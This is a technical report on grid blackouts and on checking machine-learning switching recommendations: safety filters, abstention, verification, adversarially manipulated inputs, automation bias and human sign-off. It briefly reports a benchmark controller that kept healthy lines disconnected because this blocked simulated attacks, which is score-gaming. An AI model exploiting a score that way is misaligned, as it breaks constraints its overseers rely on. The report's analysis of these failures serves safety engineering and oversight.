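The same line had tripped in July without causing a blackout. This time, its power shifted onto lines to the north and through the lower-voltage network of Imperial Irrigation District, a Californian grid company. Two of the company's transformers immediately carried 130 per cent of their normal rating. Their emergency rating was 110 per cent and their relays tripped at about 127 per cent, so the relays disconnected both within 40 seconds.

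A third transformer tripped at 15:32. Its relay should have tripped at 120 per cent of the normal rating, but someone had set it to 207 per cent by mistake. This kept the transformer connected for about four extra minutes, but even the quickest nearby turbines needed about ten minutes to reach full output.

Meanwhile, the line's owner said it would be back in service within minutes, but the phase angle across the open line exceeded the 60-degree limit for reclosing, and the company's control-room operators couldn't see this at first. The reliability coordinator issued no orders during the 11 minutes. California's grid operator thought it had half an hour, so it called on a generator that needed 20 minutes to start.

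Automatic schemes then made things worse. A remedial action scheme tripped more than 400 megawatts of generation in Mexico, which put more load on the lines into San Diego from the north. When the total current on those lines stayed above 8,000 amps, a second scheme disconnected them. San Diego and its neighbours lost power in less than 30 seconds, and both units of the San Onofre nuclear power station tripped. Restoring power to everyone in San Diego took 12 hours. FERC and NERC found that none of the companies, including the second scheme's owner, had studied how that scheme would affect the reliability of the wider grid.

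FERC and NERC's simulations suggest that better forecasting could have changed the outcome. If generators near San Diego had been producing 600 megawatts more before the line tripped, and generators in Arizona 600 less, the first two transformers would have carried about 111 per cent of their normal rating and stayed connected. The companies missed this partly because they left much of their neighbours' equipment out of their planning studies and treated the lower-voltage network as unimportant.

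One company, Imperial Irrigation District, did have a useful warning. Forty-four minutes before the line tripped, its software calculated that losing one of the first two transformers would overload and trip the other. The control-room operator wasn't watching the software's display, and its alarm made no sound. FERC and NERC say he could have reduced the load on the transformers in time to lessen the damage.

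The rest of this account is inference. Ticking off each step as it was finished would probably have prevented the technician's mistake, but lightning could have tripped the same line and exposed the same weakness. Faster automatic action might have helped if it had cut some demand in San Diego before the current reached 8,000 amps. The problem with the existing automatic schemes, which were fast enough, was that engineers hadn't studied how they would work together.

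### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was the first on the European grid to result from cascading overvoltage. A 49-member expert panel investigated it for ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission grid companies. ENTSO-E's briefing on the findings, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), attributes the blackout to several causes, beginning with swings in power and voltage earlier that day.

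The Spanish and French grid companies followed an agreed procedure that calmed these swings but also reduced the load on Spain's transmission lines, and lightly loaded lines raise the voltage. A line always produces some reactive power, while the amount it absorbs grows with the square of the current. For example, a line might produce 60 megavars of reactive power and absorb all 60 when carrying 600 megawatts. At 300 megawatts, it would absorb only 15, and the other 45 would flow into the grid and raise the voltage.

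Equipment that should have held the voltage down absorbed too little reactive power. Many wind and solar farms absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. A solar farm that cut its output from 100 to 50 megawatts might therefore have cut its absorption from 20 to 10 megavars when the grid needed more. Some conventional power stations also absorbed less than the rules required.

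Spain also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but staff had to connect them by hand. They had disconnected some during the earlier swings, when the voltage was low. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected, and there wasn't time to connect the rest.

The collapse then happened very quickly:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation trips around Granada |
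| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts trips around Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts trips across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The remaining alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |

Each generator that tripped had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage and caused more to trip. Some generators had protection settings that didn't meet the requirements or suit the needs of the grid. Spain also allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt network, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little margin between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage at which generators disconnect.

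Automatic load shedding operated in Spain and Portugal but couldn't stop a collapse caused by overvoltage. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which can raise the voltage further. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of load and took 16 hours to restore power, while Portugal lost 5,900 megawatts and took 12 hours.

The case for faster automatic action is strongest here, because nobody could have diagnosed the problem and connected the reactors in the last 24 seconds. Automatic reactors, or wind and solar farms that responded to voltage, might have stopped the rise before the first generators tripped. This is analysis rather than a simulation result, but ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) says that the technology for the panel's recommendations already exists. The automation would also have had to guard against low voltage,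 which connecting too many reactors during the earlier swings could have caused.

A voltage forecast might have helped, but an overload forecast would have reassured operators, because the lines were lightly loaded. A person checking more carefully before 12:32 could also have helped, for example by asking how calming the swings would affect the voltage and whether enough reactors were ready. Once the generators began to trip, asking a person to approve each action would have been useless.

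### Harm from machine-learning recommendations

The official accounts of these four blackouts don't attribute any of the harmful actions to a machine-learning recommendation. That is weak evidence that such recommendations are safe, because control rooms have used few of them. The first three blackouts happened long before tools such as GridOptions existed.

Even several years without a harmful recommendation would leave a lot of doubt about a tool's safety. If 3 in every 1,000 recommendations were harmful, the first 1,000 would still have a 5 per cent chance of including none. A tool that gave one recommendation each evening would take nearly three years to reach 1,000, and many of those evenings would be too quiet to test it properly.

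Investigators could also miss the software's role. If a control-room operator follows a bad suggestion, the switching log may show only the operator's order. To find the cause, investigators would need a record of what the software recommended, what data it used, and what the operator saw before acting.

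## How can a model recommend a harmful action, and what checks catch it?

A model can recommend a harmful switching action because its data about the grid is wrong, or because it selects a bad action despite correct data. Testing the action in an independent simulation catches most errors of the second kind. The simulation is much less likely to catch errors caused by wrong data, because it usually runs on the same measurements and switch records as the model.

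### Scores that leave out a constraint

A model that learns to keep line loadings low may break any rule its score doesn't include. In the AI4RealNet benchmark, for example, Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller kept healthy lines disconnected because doing so blocked simulated attacks.

*Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova, 2024) compares two rule-based agents on a simulated 14-node grid. The greedy agent simulates every possible action and picks the one that most reduces the highest line loading. The N-1 agent also simulates losing individual lines after each action, and picks the topology that best withstands those losses. With no outages, the greedy agent completed 99.7 per cent of days and the N-1 agent completed all of them. When lines failed at random twice a day, the greedy agent completed 82 per cent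 and the N-1 agent 92 per cent. Testing only without outages would have hidden most of the difference between them.

Even the N-1 agent's check skips several lines, because the grid was almost impossible to run without them. A real grid company can't skip those lines, so it would have to change generation or demand in advance.

A score can also count very different mistakes equally. Two fault detectors might each be right in 990 of 1,000 tests, though one trips unnecessarily ten times and the other misses ten faults. *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (2026) criticises the usual accuracy scores for ignoring this difference. In its tests, missed trips were most consistently linked to high-resistance faults, such as a wire lying on dry ground, which can kill someone.

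### Unfamiliar conditions

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it now operates in. New equipment or extreme weather can cause it. *Topology-Aware Graph Neural Network-based State Estimation for PMU-Unobservable Power Systems* (2025) explains that conventional neural networks for state estimation typically need retraining after a topology change. A graph neural network, however, stayed fairly accurate after one or two line outages on a simulated 2,000-node Texas grid.

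The usual check is for the software to abstain when conditions look unfamiliar. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the general approach from safety engineering: define the conditions the system is meant for, detect when it has left them, and switch to a safe fallback.

Checking each measurement separately isn't enough, because an unusual combination can consist of ordinary values. Suppose demand in two neighbouring towns has a correlation $c$ of 0.9. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the towns' distances from their average demand, in standard deviations, the distance of the pair from normal conditions is

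$$D = \sqrt{\frac{z_1^2 - 2c\,z_1z_2 + z_2^2}{1-c^2}}.$$

$D$ is 1.5 if both towns are 1.5 standard deviations above average, but 6.7 if one is 1.5 above and the other 1.5 below. Software with a cut-off of 3 would abstain in the second case.

This method can miss a change in what a reading means. Suppose a substation's load reads 20 megawatts, which is normal for the training data. Since that data was collected, customers have installed solar panels, and the 20 megawatts is now 60 of demand minus 40 of solar output. A passing cloud could triple the load within minutes, but the reading still looks normal. Another problem is that the software will abstain most often in storms, when control-room operators have the least time to search for a solution themselves.

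### Putting a filter around the agent

A penalty in the reward discourages a reinforcement-learning agent from overloading lines, but the agent can still overload them. Developers can add a filter that simulates each proposed action and blocks the unsafe ones, regardless of how the agent chose them.

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, uses a short list of permitted actions: do nothing, or disconnect a single line. The filter simulates one step ahead and calculates the loading $\hat\rho_l$ of each line $l$ as a share of its limit. If the agent proposes action $\tilde a$, the software carries out

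$$a = \begin{cases} \tilde a & \text{if } \max_l \hat\rho_l(\tilde a) \le 0.98 \\ \text{do nothing} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Malik tested this on a 14-node grid with a forced line outage. Each of the 20 runs lasted at most 200 steps, or about 17 hours:

| | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Agent with filter | 158 | 114% | 24 |
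| Two-level agent with filter | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The filter tripled the agent's survival time, but the peak loading was still far above the filter's own limit, probably because a veto only stops the proposed action and can't relieve a line that the outage has already overloaded. The two-level agent, which first chooses a goal for the topology, proposed better actions and so needed few vetoes. On a larger grid, every version, including the agent with no filter, survived all 200 steps, so that test provides little evidence about the filter's value.

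This filter also ignores the N-1 rule, so it could approve the dangerous switching action in the earlier three-node example.

De Jong and colleagues tested more thorough checks. They trained a neural network to imitate their rule-based agents, then added simulations:

| Agent | Days completed, no outages | Days completed, random outages | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 96.3% | 86.3% | 0.0006 seconds |
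| With a simulation check | 98.95% | 89.6% | 0.01 seconds |
| With a check and the N-1 agent as fallback | 99.97% | 95.2% | 0.09 seconds |
| N-1 agent alone | 100% | 92.4% | 4.7 seconds |

The version with the N-1 fallback was about 50 times as fast as the N-1 agent and did better under random outages, which is good evidence for combining a learned model with simulation. But the grid had only 14 nodes, and when lines failed at random, this version still failed to keep it running on about one day in 21.

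Filters can also catch harmful actions proposed by language models. Subrahmanyam and Choudhary (2026), in *FLARE*, had five models restore power on simulated distribution lines after a fault. Before the software closes a tie to a neighbouring line, a guard checks that this wouldn't create a loop or re-energise the fault, then runs a power flow to check voltages and loadings. Over 78,750 attempts, the guard rejected 15,706 actions, and 96.4 per cent of those would have caused a real violation, most often an overload. None of the actions it let through broke the limits it checks.

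The five models are small and date from 2024 and 2025, so stronger models would probably make fewer unsafe proposals. The more serious limitation is that the guard uses the simulator's true state, which no control room has. The guard also assumes that load is balanced across the three phases and doesn't check short-circuit currents.

### One proposal, check by check

Suppose a forecast puts line 3 at 520 megawatts at six o'clock, above its limit of 500. An agent proposes opening a bus coupler and disconnecting line 4. A careful system might handle the proposal like this:

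1. The software confirms that the measurements are recent and that the state estimator has found a consistent picture of the grid.
2. It compares conditions with the training data. The distance $D$ is 1.8, below the cut-off of 3, so it doesn't abstain.
3. It finds both switches on the list of permitted actions and confirms that neither has a maintenance tag.
4. It counts the moves. The limit is three an hour, so two are allowed.
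5. It runs a full power flow. Line 3 would drop to 440 megawatts, and every other line would stay within its limit.
6. It simulates the loss of each element. If line 7 tripped, line 5 would carry 590 megawatts, above its emergency rating of 540. The software rejects the proposal.
7. The agent's second choice is to open only the coupler. Line 3 would then carry 470 megawatts, and losing line 7 would put 510 on line 5. This version passes.
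8. Further simulations check that the generators would stay in step and that relays could still detect faults.
9. If the grid company requires sign-off, a control-room operator reviews the proposal. The software then repeats the checks with fresh measurements, because conditions may have changed in the meantime.
10. The software sends the command, and an interlock at the substation blocks it if the switch can't move safely.
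11. The software compares the result with the prediction. A flow of 474 megawatts on line 3 would be close enough. A flow of 530 would mean that something in the grid model was wrong, so the software would stop switching and alert the control room.

The interlock in step 10 is useful because it doesn't depend on the model or on the control room's data. It uses local wiring or simple logic to block actions such as closing an earthing switch onto a live line. In Arizona in 2011, an interlock that blocked step 9 until the technician had completed step 8 would have prevented the arc. But an interlock only responds to conditions at its own substation, so it can't prevent an overload on a line 200 kilometres away.

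A limit on the number of moves reduces the damage that a faulty program can do before someone notices. But it can also block a good plan that needs more moves, or stop the program partway through. The software therefore has to check the whole plan against the limit before making the first move.

### When the checker shares the wrong data

Suppose a faulty contact reports the wrong position for line 8, so the records show it as closed when it is open. In step 7, the software calculated that half of line 7's 300 megawatts would shift to line 5, which already carries 360, for a total of 510. With line 8 open, 80 per cent would shift, and line 5 would carry 600 megawatts, well above its emergency rating.

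Every check would still pass, including the comparison in step 11, because the error matters only after line 7 trips. If line 8 normally carries almost no power, the present measurements look right whether the line is open or closed.

*Cyber-Resilient System Identification for Power Grid through Bayesian Integration* (2025) uses the term "topology error" for an outage that the status data fail to report correctly. One possible check is to infer the topology from the measurements and compare it with the records. *Adaptive State Estimation Under Topological Uncertainty in Unobservable Primary Distribution Systems* (2026) does this on a simulated 240-node distribution grid, where nine switches allow 84 topologies. If a neural network infers a topology that differs from the one on record, the software updates its state-estimation model using 3,600 new simulated examples, a tenth of the number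 used to train the original. This can catch an error that noticeably changes the flows or voltages, so it would struggle with line 8 until the line was needed.

Faulty sensors are usually easier to catch, because the state estimator can compare each reading with the others. It finds the best estimate by minimising $J$, a weighted sum of squared errors, and the remaining value of $J$ measures how much the readings disagree. Suppose three meters on one line each have a typical error of 5 megawatts and read 400, 402 and 460. The best estimate is their average, 420.7, and $J$ is about 93. Ordinary errors would push $J$ above 9.2 only one time in 100, so the software discards the 460 reading, which fits worst, and gets a new estimate of 401. With only two meters, reading 400 and 460, the software could detect that one was wrong but not which, and with one meter it would have no other reading to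 compare.

In *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (2026), Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues measured the effects of both kinds of error. Their software controls solar panels, car chargers and heat pumps rather than switches, and they tested it on the layout of a real German grid. It reduced the total size of the voltage and loading violations by 98.9 per cent with accurate data and by 98.8 per cent with realistic sensor noise. When the researchers trained it on a grid model with typical errors of 5 per cent in the properties of each line, the reduction fell to 79.6 per cent, and the share of violations that it failed to detect rose from 0.3 to 9.2 per cent.

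A grid company might therefore gain more from correcting its network records than from buying more precise sensors. But the two tests weren't equally severe, and neither included a sensor that had failed completely.

A power flow on the same data as the model catches some errors and misses others:

| Error | Does the power flow catch it? | What else could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The model ignores the N-1 rule | Yes, if the software simulates each loss | Tests with random outages |
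| The model chooses badly in unusual weather | Usually, if the data are right | Abstention |
| The records show an open switch as closed | No | A flow measurement or a crew |
| The database has the wrong limit for a line | No | Comparison with the relay settings at both ends |
| The demand forecast is too low | No | Simulation of several forecasts |
| Generators fall out of step seconds after switching | No, because it calculates a steady state | Dynamic simulation |

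Subrahmanyam and Choudhary's results also suggest that a check adds little if it relies on information the model already has. Their agents could simulate switching actions, but only from the incomplete reports they had received. On a scale from 0 for the best known plan to 1 for doing nothing, removing this tool changed the average score by at most about 0.02.

### Manipulated data

Deliberate errors are harder to detect than random ones because they can be consistent with each other. If all three meters in the earlier example falsely read 460 megawatts, $J$ is zero.

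Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested a reinforcement-learning agent on a simulated 14-node grid. They changed the data the agent received but not the grid itself. In one test, a new random error had a 20 per cent chance of appearing at each step and lasted half an hour on average. The agent kept the grid running for about 95 per cent of its normal time. That figure fell below 30 per cent when a second program learned which manipulations did the most harm.

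The harmful program changed only about 53 of every 1,000 decisions, so a system can behave normally most of the time and still fail. Some of the changes were crude enough for a simple plausibility check to catch, so a well-protected system might do better than the test suggests.

Grid companies can also train software to recognise manipulated data. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) warn in *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* that such data can pass the standard test and that learned detectors often stop working after a topology change. Their detector uses the mismatch that remains between measurements and estimates after state estimation, instead of the raw measurements. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed above 0.98 when the topology changed on four test grids. False alarms could still be a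 problem in service. A detector with a 1 per cent false-positive rate that checks the data every five minutes would raise about three a day.

The UK and the European Union attributed a December 2025 attack on Poland's grid to Russia's Federal Security Service, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB* (2026). The attackers tried to install destructive software and disrupt communication between renewable-energy equipment and distribution grid operators, but they didn't cause widespread disruption.

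In August 2026, US authorities disrupted a China-backed operation that had used hijacked internet-connected devices for years. Its targets included the Department of Energy and power companies, according to court records described in *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026). The same month, *Iran-backed hackers shut down UK power plant for four days* (Tracey, 2026) cited newspaper reports that Iran-linked hackers had shut down a small British generator.

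On 5 December 2026, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of AI-enabled campaigns, running since at least October, that target several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide. The warning doesn't name any power companies, and the methods it lists mostly involve websites, logins and cloud services. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA said earlier that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, including some on critical infrastructure.

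These accounts show that capable groups are trying to get into energy companies' systems, so it would be unwise to assume that the data behind a switching recommendation will always be free of tampering. None of the accounts, however, describes an attacker manipulating that data.

The FBI advises that a system that reads untrusted outside information, such as emails, should be unable to change settings without human validation. A language model that reads customers' outage reports therefore shouldn't be able to open a breaker on its own. The FBI also advises isolating affected computers automatically, because AI-enabled attacks move faster than people can respond. In a control room, this could cut off measurements that operators need, so the grid company should have a tested backup before automating isolation.

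### Updates and errors at many sites

A model can change after it has passed its tests. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a September 2026 article by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, warns that a vendor's update can alter the recommendations operators see without going through the grid company's change-approval process. That process may cover the software's version number and settings but not a model that runs on the vendor's servers.

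The grid company can require the vendor to keep the model fixed until engineers have tested its replacement. One test is to run both versions on the same 1,000 past cases. If the versions disagree on 30, engineers can simulate those cases to see which version did better. Engineers also need to check some of the other 970, since both versions may make the same mistake.

The new version can then run on live data without controlling anything. Engineers compare its recommendations with what the operators did and simulate the cases where they differ. This can reveal faults that tests on past cases miss, such as a delayed data link or a meter that reports kilowatts instead of megawatts. But a three-month trial in spring provides little evidence of how the software would perform in a heatwave. It also can't fully test a sequence of actions, because the grid responds to what the operators do, not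 to what the software recommends.

Installing the same model at many sites creates a further risk. Suppose 100 substations each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of a harmful action. If the errors are independent, ten substations would practically never err on the same day. If the errors all come from one shared flaw and the same weather triggers it everywhere, all 100 substations could err together about once every three years. The N-1 rule offers little protection against so many errors at once.

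To limit the risk, a grid company can introduce an update at a few sites first and set a grid-wide cap on the number of switches that may move. A cap at each site isn't enough, because one switch could move at each of 100 substations without exceeding any site's cap.

### Proofs and readable policies

Formal verification proves that a neural network's output stays within limits for every input in a given range, whereas testing covers only the cases someone tries. The simplest method calculates the highest and lowest values each part of the network can produce.

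Suppose a tiny neural network estimates a line's flow as $300 + h_1 - h_2$ megawatts, where $h_1 = \max(0, x)$, $h_2 = \max(0, x/2)$, and the input $x$ is between 0 and 100. Bounding each term separately gives $h_1$ at most 100 and $h_2$ at least 0, so the estimate can't exceed 400. But both terms depend on the same $x$, and the true maximum is 350. If the limit is 380, the neural network is safe, but this method can't prove it.

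Exact methods avoid the problem by working out which of the network's units can be active together. Each unit can be active or inactive, so 30 units have about a billion combinations, which makes exact proofs practical mainly for small networks.

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, use a faster method and include the worst-case violations in training, so that the network learns to reduce them. On grids of up to 793 nodes, they calculated guaranteed bounds on how far each operating limit could be exceeded. These bounds don't always guarantee safety, since a bound may only prove that a line will never exceed its limit by more than, say, 2 per cent.

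The proof is easier if the network predicts voltages directly. If it predicts generator settings instead, a separate program has to calculate the voltages, and most verification methods can't follow the calculation through that program. But directly predicted voltages may not match the actual demand. Giraud and colleagues accept a total imbalance of up to 1 per cent, which would be 100 megawatts on a 10,000-megawatt grid.

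Their networks choose generator settings and voltages, not switching actions. A topology change alters the equations behind the proof, so engineers would need a new proof for each topology. The proof also assumes that the inputs and limits are correct, so it would not catch the wrong record for line 8.

Another option is to use a policy that engineers can read. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a neural network to control a 14-node grid, then trained a decision tree to imitate it. The tree has only 100 possible outcomes. It completed 59 of 100 three-week tests, compared with 37 for the neural network and 3 for doing nothing. Making the policy readable did not reduce performance in this case, though the neural network may not have been fully trained.

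Reading the tree also shows that its first branches depend mostly on which busbar a piece of equipment is connected to, whereas the neural network relied mainly on line loadings. The tree could therefore choose badly if a familiar topology came with unfamiliar flows, or if a switch record was wrong. In one test that it completed, it briefly pushed a line above 120 per cent of its limit. Dmitruka and Freivalds conclude that the tree would still need action filters, N-1 checks and a fallback.

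### Rollback and fallback

Reversing a switching action that has an unexpected effect can work if the grid is still stable and the software detects the effect quickly. In 2006, however, the Landesbergen-Wehrendorf line tripped two seconds after E.ON Netz connected the busbars, which left no time to disconnect them.

Returning the switches to their old positions may not return the grid to its old state. The phase angle across an open line may be too large for reclosing, as it was in Arizona in 2011, and a tripped power station may need hours to restart. Customers may draw more power after an outage than before, because their heaters or air conditioners all start at once. If a district used 10 megawatts before the outage and needs 16 when power returns, a line with a limit of 14 can't resupply it all in one step. Other effects are permanent, such as burned contacts, a fire, or the death of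 someone working on the line.

The checks before an action therefore matter more than the ability to undo it. Engineers can also simulate the reverse action in advance and let the software act alone only if both actions would be safe. This won't cover every failure, because the grid may have changed by the time someone needs to reverse the action.

*Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) tested a rule-based agent that prioritises topologies able to withstand a line outage and returns to the original topology when it can. Together, these two changes improved the agent's performance by 27 per cent.

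If the software fails or makes no recommendation, the grid company needs another way to run the grid. Protection relays should keep working without the software, and control-room operators should be able to block its commands and operate switches manually. The manual controls also need a connection to the equipment that doesn't pass through the software's server, because they would otherwise stop working when that server failed.

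The operators take over the grid as the software left it, perhaps with three substations split in an arrangement they have never used. Limiting the software to topologies the operators know makes the takeover easier, even if it rules out some cheaper options. The software should also record each change and its reason, and the display should show which switches are not in their normal positions. If a line is already overloaded, turning the software off leaves it overloaded, so the grid company needs a prepared response, such as a power station that can start quickly or a remedial action scheme.

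## Does human sign-off catch bad recommendations?

Sign-off is most useful when the control-room operator has information that isn't in the software's data. A crew may have started work near a line before anyone tagged it. A hospital may depend on the line this week because its backup generator is broken. A technician may have phoned that morning to say that a meter is faulty. Simulating the action wouldn't reveal any of these problems if the simulation used the same data.

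Operators also sometimes reject good recommendations. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations a year and 20 are harmful. If operators reject 60 per cent of the harmful ones and 5 per cent of the rest, they stop 12 harmful actions, approve 8, and block 49 that would have helped. The case for sign-off depends heavily on these two rejection rates, and nobody has measured them well for power grids.

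### Why people approve bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes the two kinds of error it causes. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. Sign-off can prevent only errors of commission, because operators have no recommendation to review when the software fails to detect an overload.

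People can also trust a machine too little, often because it has given many false alarms. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found under-reliance on AI to be more common than over-reliance.

Operators may also lose situational awareness, which is their knowledge of what the grid is doing and what is likely to happen next. If they approve a finished plan instead of working out a fix by hand, they may not learn which lines are heavily loaded and which power stations could help. They will need that knowledge if the plan goes wrong.

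Alarm overload leaves less time for each review. If 12 recommendations arrive in an hour and each takes 10 minutes to check properly, the operator has two hours of work to do in one.

Operators' skills can also decay. If software solves 38 of the 40 difficult overloads that an operator used to solve each year, the operator gets to practise on only two, and those are probably the hardest. Laboratory experiments are usually too short to measure this decay.

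### What the experiments found

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. The degree is higher if the machine does more of a step, or if it takes over later steps, such as choosing an action as well as analysing the situation. For each measure, they calculated a rank correlation with the degree of automation, on a scale from −1 to 1:

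| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tended to help while it worked and to hurt when it stopped. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The correlations show the direction of each effect but not its size, and the last two are only borderline statistically significant.

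Performance after a breakdown suffered most when the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action, as a switching recommender does. In experiments that included this change, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90, though that figure appears to come from only two experiments.

The breakdown results are also better evidence about how well operators take over from a failed tool than about how well they review its advice. Operators usually know when a tool has stopped working, but a bad recommendation can look just like a good one.

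*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* reports experiments on a supervisory control task in which automation bias appeared at every degree of automation tested, but problems with returning to manual control appeared only with the most automated aid. Limiting software to giving advice may therefore make it easier for people to take over without making them better at spotting errors.

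Most of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear crews in a full power plant simulator. With more automation, the crews had better situational awareness and handled failures no worse.

Wickens and colleagues replied that in that study a valve in the simulated plant failed, while the software supporting the crews kept working. They added that each condition had only eight crews, and that the crews' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect. The objection about the valve is convincing. The study shows that working software needn't make experts worse at handling a plant failure, but it doesn't test whether they notice when the software is wrong. Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings, and they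 consider the question open.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) gives a better reason for optimism about experts. It found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that reported little or none. Five of the nine used crowd workers, who had no stake in the task and a reason to finish quickly. In others, experts did tasks that weren't part of their work. The few of the nine that gave experts realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias, and all four of the other studies gave experts realistic tasks.

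Control-room operators are experts doing their own jobs, so they may well be less biased than the crowd workers. But most of the studies that found bias also involved predictions, which are harder to check than facts about the present, so some of the difference may come from the task rather than the people. Operators also rely on a prediction when they approve a plan for tomorrow's overload. Even experts reproduced some of the laboratory results in a complex, realistic control simulation, according to Balfe's *Impact of Automation*.

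### Evidence from grid control rooms

*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) reports a pilot test of ACAT at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. ACAT is an early tool that uses a neural network to recommend ways to fix breaches of the N-1 rule. The one participant worked through seven scenarios on a simulated 118-node grid, with and without ACAT.

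He was slower with ACAT in four scenarios and faster in three, including one he solved from memory. He said interpreting the advice took longer than fixing the problem without it, partly because ACAT identified places by number instead of by the substation names operators know. He also trusted ACAT less than the written procedures in most scenarios.

ACAT recommended disconnecting customers too often, and the participant rejected this advice and managed every scenario without disconnecting anyone. But the error was easy to recognise because operators disconnect customers only as a last resort. A plausible plan that fails only after a second line trips would be a harder test.

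In another scenario, the participant introduced an error himself. He found a solution that cleared every violation in a trial simulation. When he moved to the console that represented the live grid, he left out one step because he was confident the rest would be enough. Some equipment stayed outside its limits as a result. If an operator changes a plan after checking it, the software should check the new version before sending any commands.

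At TenneT, Viebahn and colleagues tested GridOptions with all eight of its users. The operators averaged 90 out of 100 for completing tasks with the tool and 69 for trust in AI. Three also rated their workload, all at the minimum. This could mean that the tool is easy to use, or that the operators didn't feel much need to check it.

The test included no poor recommendations, so its results can't show which of these explanations is right. In the last two of the 20 steps in a normal review, operators open a substation diagram and look at the exact switching actions. They sometimes skipped these steps because they already knew the actions. Skipping them saves time when the plan is familiar and correct, but the operator could miss a mistake in the plan.

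More recent work at TenneT is about design. For *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) asked operators to think aloud in two control-room sessions, then designed ways for them to steer the software's search. They didn't test whether operators caught errors. The AI4RealNet project has developed protocols for measuring trust and workload, with 62 performance measures and 12 scenarios across power, rail and air traffic. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's report for the year to September 2025, includes no results from operators.

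The two user tests covered nine people in total, and neither included a deliberately wrong recommendation. This is far too little evidence to estimate how many harmful switching actions human sign-off would prevent.

Researchers have run larger experiments in other control rooms. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes one with 92 participants in a simulated chemical process. Four groups of 23 had different levels of support, including alarm filtering, on-screen procedures and AI advice, which lets researchers separate the effect of the AI from the effect of having fewer alarms. However, the participants' average age was 25, and only some knew control-room work. A similar experiment with experienced grid operators and planted errors would be much more informative than anything available now.

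### How long one approval takes

In the process that Tjhay and colleagues describe, the operator receives a recommendation with its predicted effect and the software's confidence in it. The operator can then accept it, ask for more information or look for another action. An illustrative time budget for one approval might look like this:

| Step | What the operator does | Quiet shift | Major disturbance |
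|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Sees the recommendation and stops other work | 0.5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Understand | Finds the overload and reads the proposed action | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Check | Reviews the simulation, including possible outages, and phones the substation about crews | 4 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Decide | Approves, rejects or asks for another option | 0.5 minutes | 1 minute |
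| Execute | Has the switches moved and confirms their positions | 3 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Total | | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |

The quiet-shift total is similar to the slower times in the ACAT pilot. Without the tool, the participant took about 5 to 10 minutes to solve each scenario the first time, assuming the published times are in seconds. He had no competing alarms and no other companies to phone.

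The time available depends partly on how quickly the line heats up. If the current stays constant, the time until the line reaches its temperature limit is roughly

$$t = \tau \ln\frac{T_\infty - T_0}{T_\infty - T_{\max}}$$

where $T_0$ is the starting temperature, $T_{\max}$ is the limit, $T_\infty$ is the temperature the line would eventually reach, and $\tau$ measures how slowly it warms. Suppose a line starts at 70 °C, has a limit of 100 °C, and has a $\tau$ of 12 minutes. If the overload would eventually heat it to 110 °C, the operator has about 17 minutes. If it would reach 150 °C, the operator has less than 6.

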